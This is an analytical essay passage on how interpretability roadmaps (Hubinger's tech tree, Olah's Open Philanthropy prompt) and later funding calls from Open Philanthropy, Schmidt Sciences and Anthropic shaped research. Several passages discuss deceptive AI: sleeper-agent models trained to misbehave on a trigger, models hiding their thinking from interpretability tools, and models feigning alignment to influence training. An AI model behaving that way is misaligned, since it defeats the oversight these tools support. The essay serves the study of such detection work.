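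People have also used the tree to say how much progress would reassure them. In a forum discussion, someone asked those who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% whether any experimental result on current or near-future models would lower their estimate below 25%. Hubinger answered that reaching level 7 of his tree on near-future models would. At that level, tools work even on a model that is trying to evade them.

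Another participant asked how anyone could test for this without having a deceptive model. Researchers might reach level 5 and try their tools on models they had trained to misbehave, but a model that became deceptive by itself could hide its thinking in ways nobody had considered. Hubinger thought that good enough test models would solve the problem, but said the existing ones were nowhere near good enough. Those came from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper in which researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared.

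A further question was whether "getting to 7" meant having tools that work or also having good reason to be more than 80% confident that they work. Test models can justify that confidence only if there is some reason to think they cover the ways real models might deceive. But researchers build their tools and test models from the same understanding, so the two are likely to have the same gaps. Suppose researchers know of 20 ways for a model to hide its aims, build a test model for each, and find that their tool catches all 20. They still wouldn't know whether it would catch a method they hadn't thought of.

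The tree gave the participants a common vocabulary, so they could discuss levels 5 and 7 without first defining them. But they had no agreed way to tell whether anyone had reached level 7, and the tree's author was the one who made reaching that level a condition for confidence. Another participant expected regulation and international coordination to change their estimate more than any technical result.

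### Olah's prompt for Open Philanthropy

A roadmap is more likely to affect funding if the funder turns it into instructions for applicants. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, did this in 2021 when it invited proposals on aligning AI systems. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) contains the part of the call that Chris Olah wrote.

Olah wanted researchers to work towards reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. He argued that developers can find known problems by testing and correct them with human feedback, but have no comparable method for problems they haven't thought to test for. In ordinary software, engineers can find some of these unanticipated problems by reading the code.

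Olah's criteria for projects required a method to work on standard networks and be able to discover unexpected algorithms. The method also needed a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding, and the effort involved could not grow exponentially with model size. He preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a loose account of the whole.

He also offered three ways to define full understanding. Researchers might explain every neuron in terms of the neurons in the layer before it, explain every weight, or rebuild the network by hand from their theory of how it works. Researchers had come closest with the image model InceptionV1, but they had explained only about 30% of its neurons. The largest reverse-engineered circuit had about 50,000 weights.

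Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per proposal, for up to two years. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the total awarded at $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy later raised the figure to $15,700,072 and named 23 recipients across all its research directions. Five were working on interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. The announcement doesn't divide the money by direction, but equal grants to all 23 would have given interpretability about $3.4 million.

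In this case a roadmap clearly affected funding, because applicants had to meet criteria Olah had written. It's less clear whether the roadmap affected what they studied, since a call for proposals also attracts people who already do the kind of work it describes.

Hubinger published the tech tree the year after this call, so it cannot have influenced the call, though the call may have influenced the tree. Olah had suggested that researchers could understand a whole network by explaining its features one at a time until none remained, and Hubinger described the same route from level 1 to level 4. Hubinger also thanked Olah for comments on the tree.

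Olah's prompt contained several questions that researchers later took up. He asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network with overlapping features into a larger one without overlaps, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders attempt. He also asked whether sparser weights would make models easier to read, and OpenAI later trained models with sparse weights. He suggested comparing the mechanisms of two models so that people would need to check only the differences for safety, and Google DeepMind later compared models before and after reasoning training. Olah had joined Anthropic by the time it published its first results with sparse autoencoders, so the prompt is good evidence of what his own team wanted to do. The only evidence that it influenced OpenAI and DeepMind is that their work came later.

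### What funders wanted by 2025

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. Seven of the areas were under the heading of model transparency, but only one of these, applying methods that use a model's internals, was among the funder's favourites.

In 2021, Olah had required a plausible path to full understanding, but Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) now welcomed "useful kludges" alongside more complete methods. It noted that interpretability had seldom beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. Its guide for applicants required applied projects to compare their methods with the strongest alternatives, both those that use a model's internals and those that don't. The guide also favoured research into why existing techniques failed.

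Coefficient Giving required applicants proposing research on finding features to say which weakness of sparse autoencoders and similar methods they would address. It thought too many people were making small improvements to a few popular techniques. It was even more cautious about designing new models to be readable, an idea it said had attracted researchers "out of proportion to its tractability". It also said it might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones in this area.

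The 2025 guide does link to Hubinger's tree, apparently in a passage on theoretical research that mentions studying a network by following how its structure develops during training. It cites the tree there for one idea in one of the 21 areas. Open Philanthropy gave a more direct reason for its choice of areas when it said that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important research.

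Calls for proposals also account for only part of a funder's spending. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, 22tom (2024) spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grants database and counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024. About 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving roughly $9 million for interpretability and everything else, even though people had been publishing interpretability roadmaps for years. In one grant, Open Philanthropy gave $737,000 over two years to a group led by Atticus Geiger, partly for research and partly for course materials and mentoring, which can affect what newcomers study as much as a published list of problems can.

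### Two meanings of deception

By 2026 Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, was offering $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Successful tools would have to beat methods that have no access to a model's weights. The programme is a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences said it might invest much more if it saw signs of meaningful progress.

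| Call | What the funder wanted from interpretability | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | A plausible path to full mechanistic understanding | Up to $1 million per proposal, and $15.7 million awarded across all research directions |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | For applied projects, a comparison with the best methods that ignore internals | About $40 million planned across 21 areas |
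| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Detection or steering of deceptive behaviour that beats methods without access to weights | $300,000 to $1 million per project |

Schmidt Sciences uses "deceptive" much more broadly than Hubinger does in the bottom row of his tree. The funder's definition covers misleading confidence, leaving out relevant information, and being agreeable at the expense of the truth. It would include a chatbot that praises a business plan it represents internally as hopeless. In the tree, a deceptive model has to be acting aligned in order to influence its training. A good detector for flattery would satisfy the funder without bringing anyone much closer to level 7, so the shared word makes the tree look more influential than the evidence supports.

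Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a competition in which blue teams must find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it is, while red teams compete against them. This is close to an auditing game, but the description doesn't credit Hubinger or Olah. The organisers could have got the idea from computer security, where contests between attackers and defenders are common. The 2026 call excludes general-purpose auditing techniques unless the project tests how they affect work on deceptive behaviour. Hubinger, by contrast, designed his game to make auditors look for any kind of fault.

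Schmidt Sciences states that its own research agenda defines the scientific scope and priorities of a related programme on trustworthy AI. The programme offers up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million for larger ones. As with Olah's prompt, the agenda influenced funding because the funder had adopted it before anyone applied.

### Amodei's date

In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei predicted an "MRI for AI", meaning tools that dependably find what is wrong with even very advanced models, and said he would "bet strongly" on it arriving within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's separate goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

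The company's goal therefore falls at least three years before the period when Amodei expected the field to succeed. The goal could be easier, since detecting most problems requires less than diagnosing problems in very advanced systems. The date also matches his forecast that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems worked, so the date may reflect when Anthropic would need the tools more than when it expected to have them.

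In the long run, Amodei wants a checkup that finds a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He compared it to a doctor using one scan to diagnose a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working. He expected such tests to be key to Anthropic's decisions about releasing its most capable models. By then, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 3% or less would be known.

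In December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of the goal. In the benchmark with 56 models, the agent's best tool, which didn't use the models' internals, succeeded in 58% of investigations. Schmidt Sciences wrote in its 2026 call that there were still no universal detectors of deceptive behaviour. Interpretability has helped Anthropic investigate particular problems, such as Claude's Russian replies, but a few successes don't show how many problems the tools would miss. Anthropic could still meet the goal if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. The essay left the goal's terms vague, but a fair test would include faults that nobody had planted.

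Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would try to use it for commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay for explanations of decisions. He thought it was too early for governments to make companies scan their models, because nobody knew what such a law should require. Instead, he proposed that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead of one or two years would give democratic countries time to improve their interpretability tools before building the most powerful systems.

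### Goodfire's investors and a five-year meeting

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The amount raised is nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy awarded across all research directions in its 2021 call. According to Silicon Valley Daily, B Capital led the round, and the new investors included Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences.

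Silicon Valley Daily reports that Goodfire works in two main areas. It extracts scientific knowledge from AI models, which it has done to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, and it changes models by training specific parts of them, including in the work that reduced hallucinations. Both were on Olah's 2019 list of uses, as microscope AI and deliberate design. He put microscope AI last, partly because of doubts about its commercial prospects, but investors have now put a large sum into a company that does a version of it. The announcement cites the company's products and partners as reasons for the investment, so there is no sign that Olah's list or any other roadmap affected the decision.

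Goodfire and Anthropic made a more direct attempt at planning in August 2025, when they held a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". Participants could write short discussion papers for it. In his paper, Potts recommended deeper theory, analysis of things people care about, more concrete improvements to models, and less focus on AI safety. But he also wanted the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way".

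Some later developments fit his advice. Goodfire's new money will pay for work in the life sciences, and Orgad and colleagues called for research that people can act on. However, Goodfire's scientific work was part of its business, and Open Philanthropy had asked for useful applications six months before the meeting. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the meeting changed anything.

### Other reasons for changes of direction

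The field's largest change of subject, from image models to language models, had little to do with any published roadmap. Amodei recalls that researchers mostly studied image models until 2020. When he, Olah and others left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they decided to study the emerging language models, and by 2021 they had built some of the mathematics and software they needed. Hubinger recommended language models for auditing games that year, with good reasons, but people at Anthropic had already started studying them.

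New tools had a similar effect. Sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, and Hubinger's tree doesn't mention them. Researchers who used them could say afterwards that they were working on level 1 of the tree, understanding individual components, but someone who chose a project from the tree alone would not have known to try them. The method attracted so many people that by 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for alternatives.

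Companies also need to solve problems in the models they sell. Lindsey gave real incidents of misbehaviour as one reason for Anthropic's new priorities, and DeepMind's team changed its strategy after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and the arrival of models that reason at length. These stated reasons for real decisions are better evidence than a citation. They suggest that a roadmap's advice can quickly lose influence when a new model behaves unexpectedly.

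Researchers' tastes also affect what is studied. Open Philanthropy's remark about readable designs implies that people kept working on them because the idea was attractive, even when progress was slow. Tastes are harder to trace than funding because people rarely cite them when explaining their choice of project. A roadmap may have more effect on newcomers, who have fewer habits and less equipment tied to a particular method. Anthropic's Alignment Science team wrote *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* partly because it kept meeting AI researchers who were interested in preventing catastrophes but struggled to choose a project.

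A funder could measure this influence directly by asking applicants what they would study without the call for proposals. It would record the answers before awarding any money, then compare them with what both successful and unsuccessful applicants did two years later. If 80 of 100 applicants had already planned the work they proposed, the call could have changed the subject of at most 20 projects, though it might still have made many of the other 80 possible.
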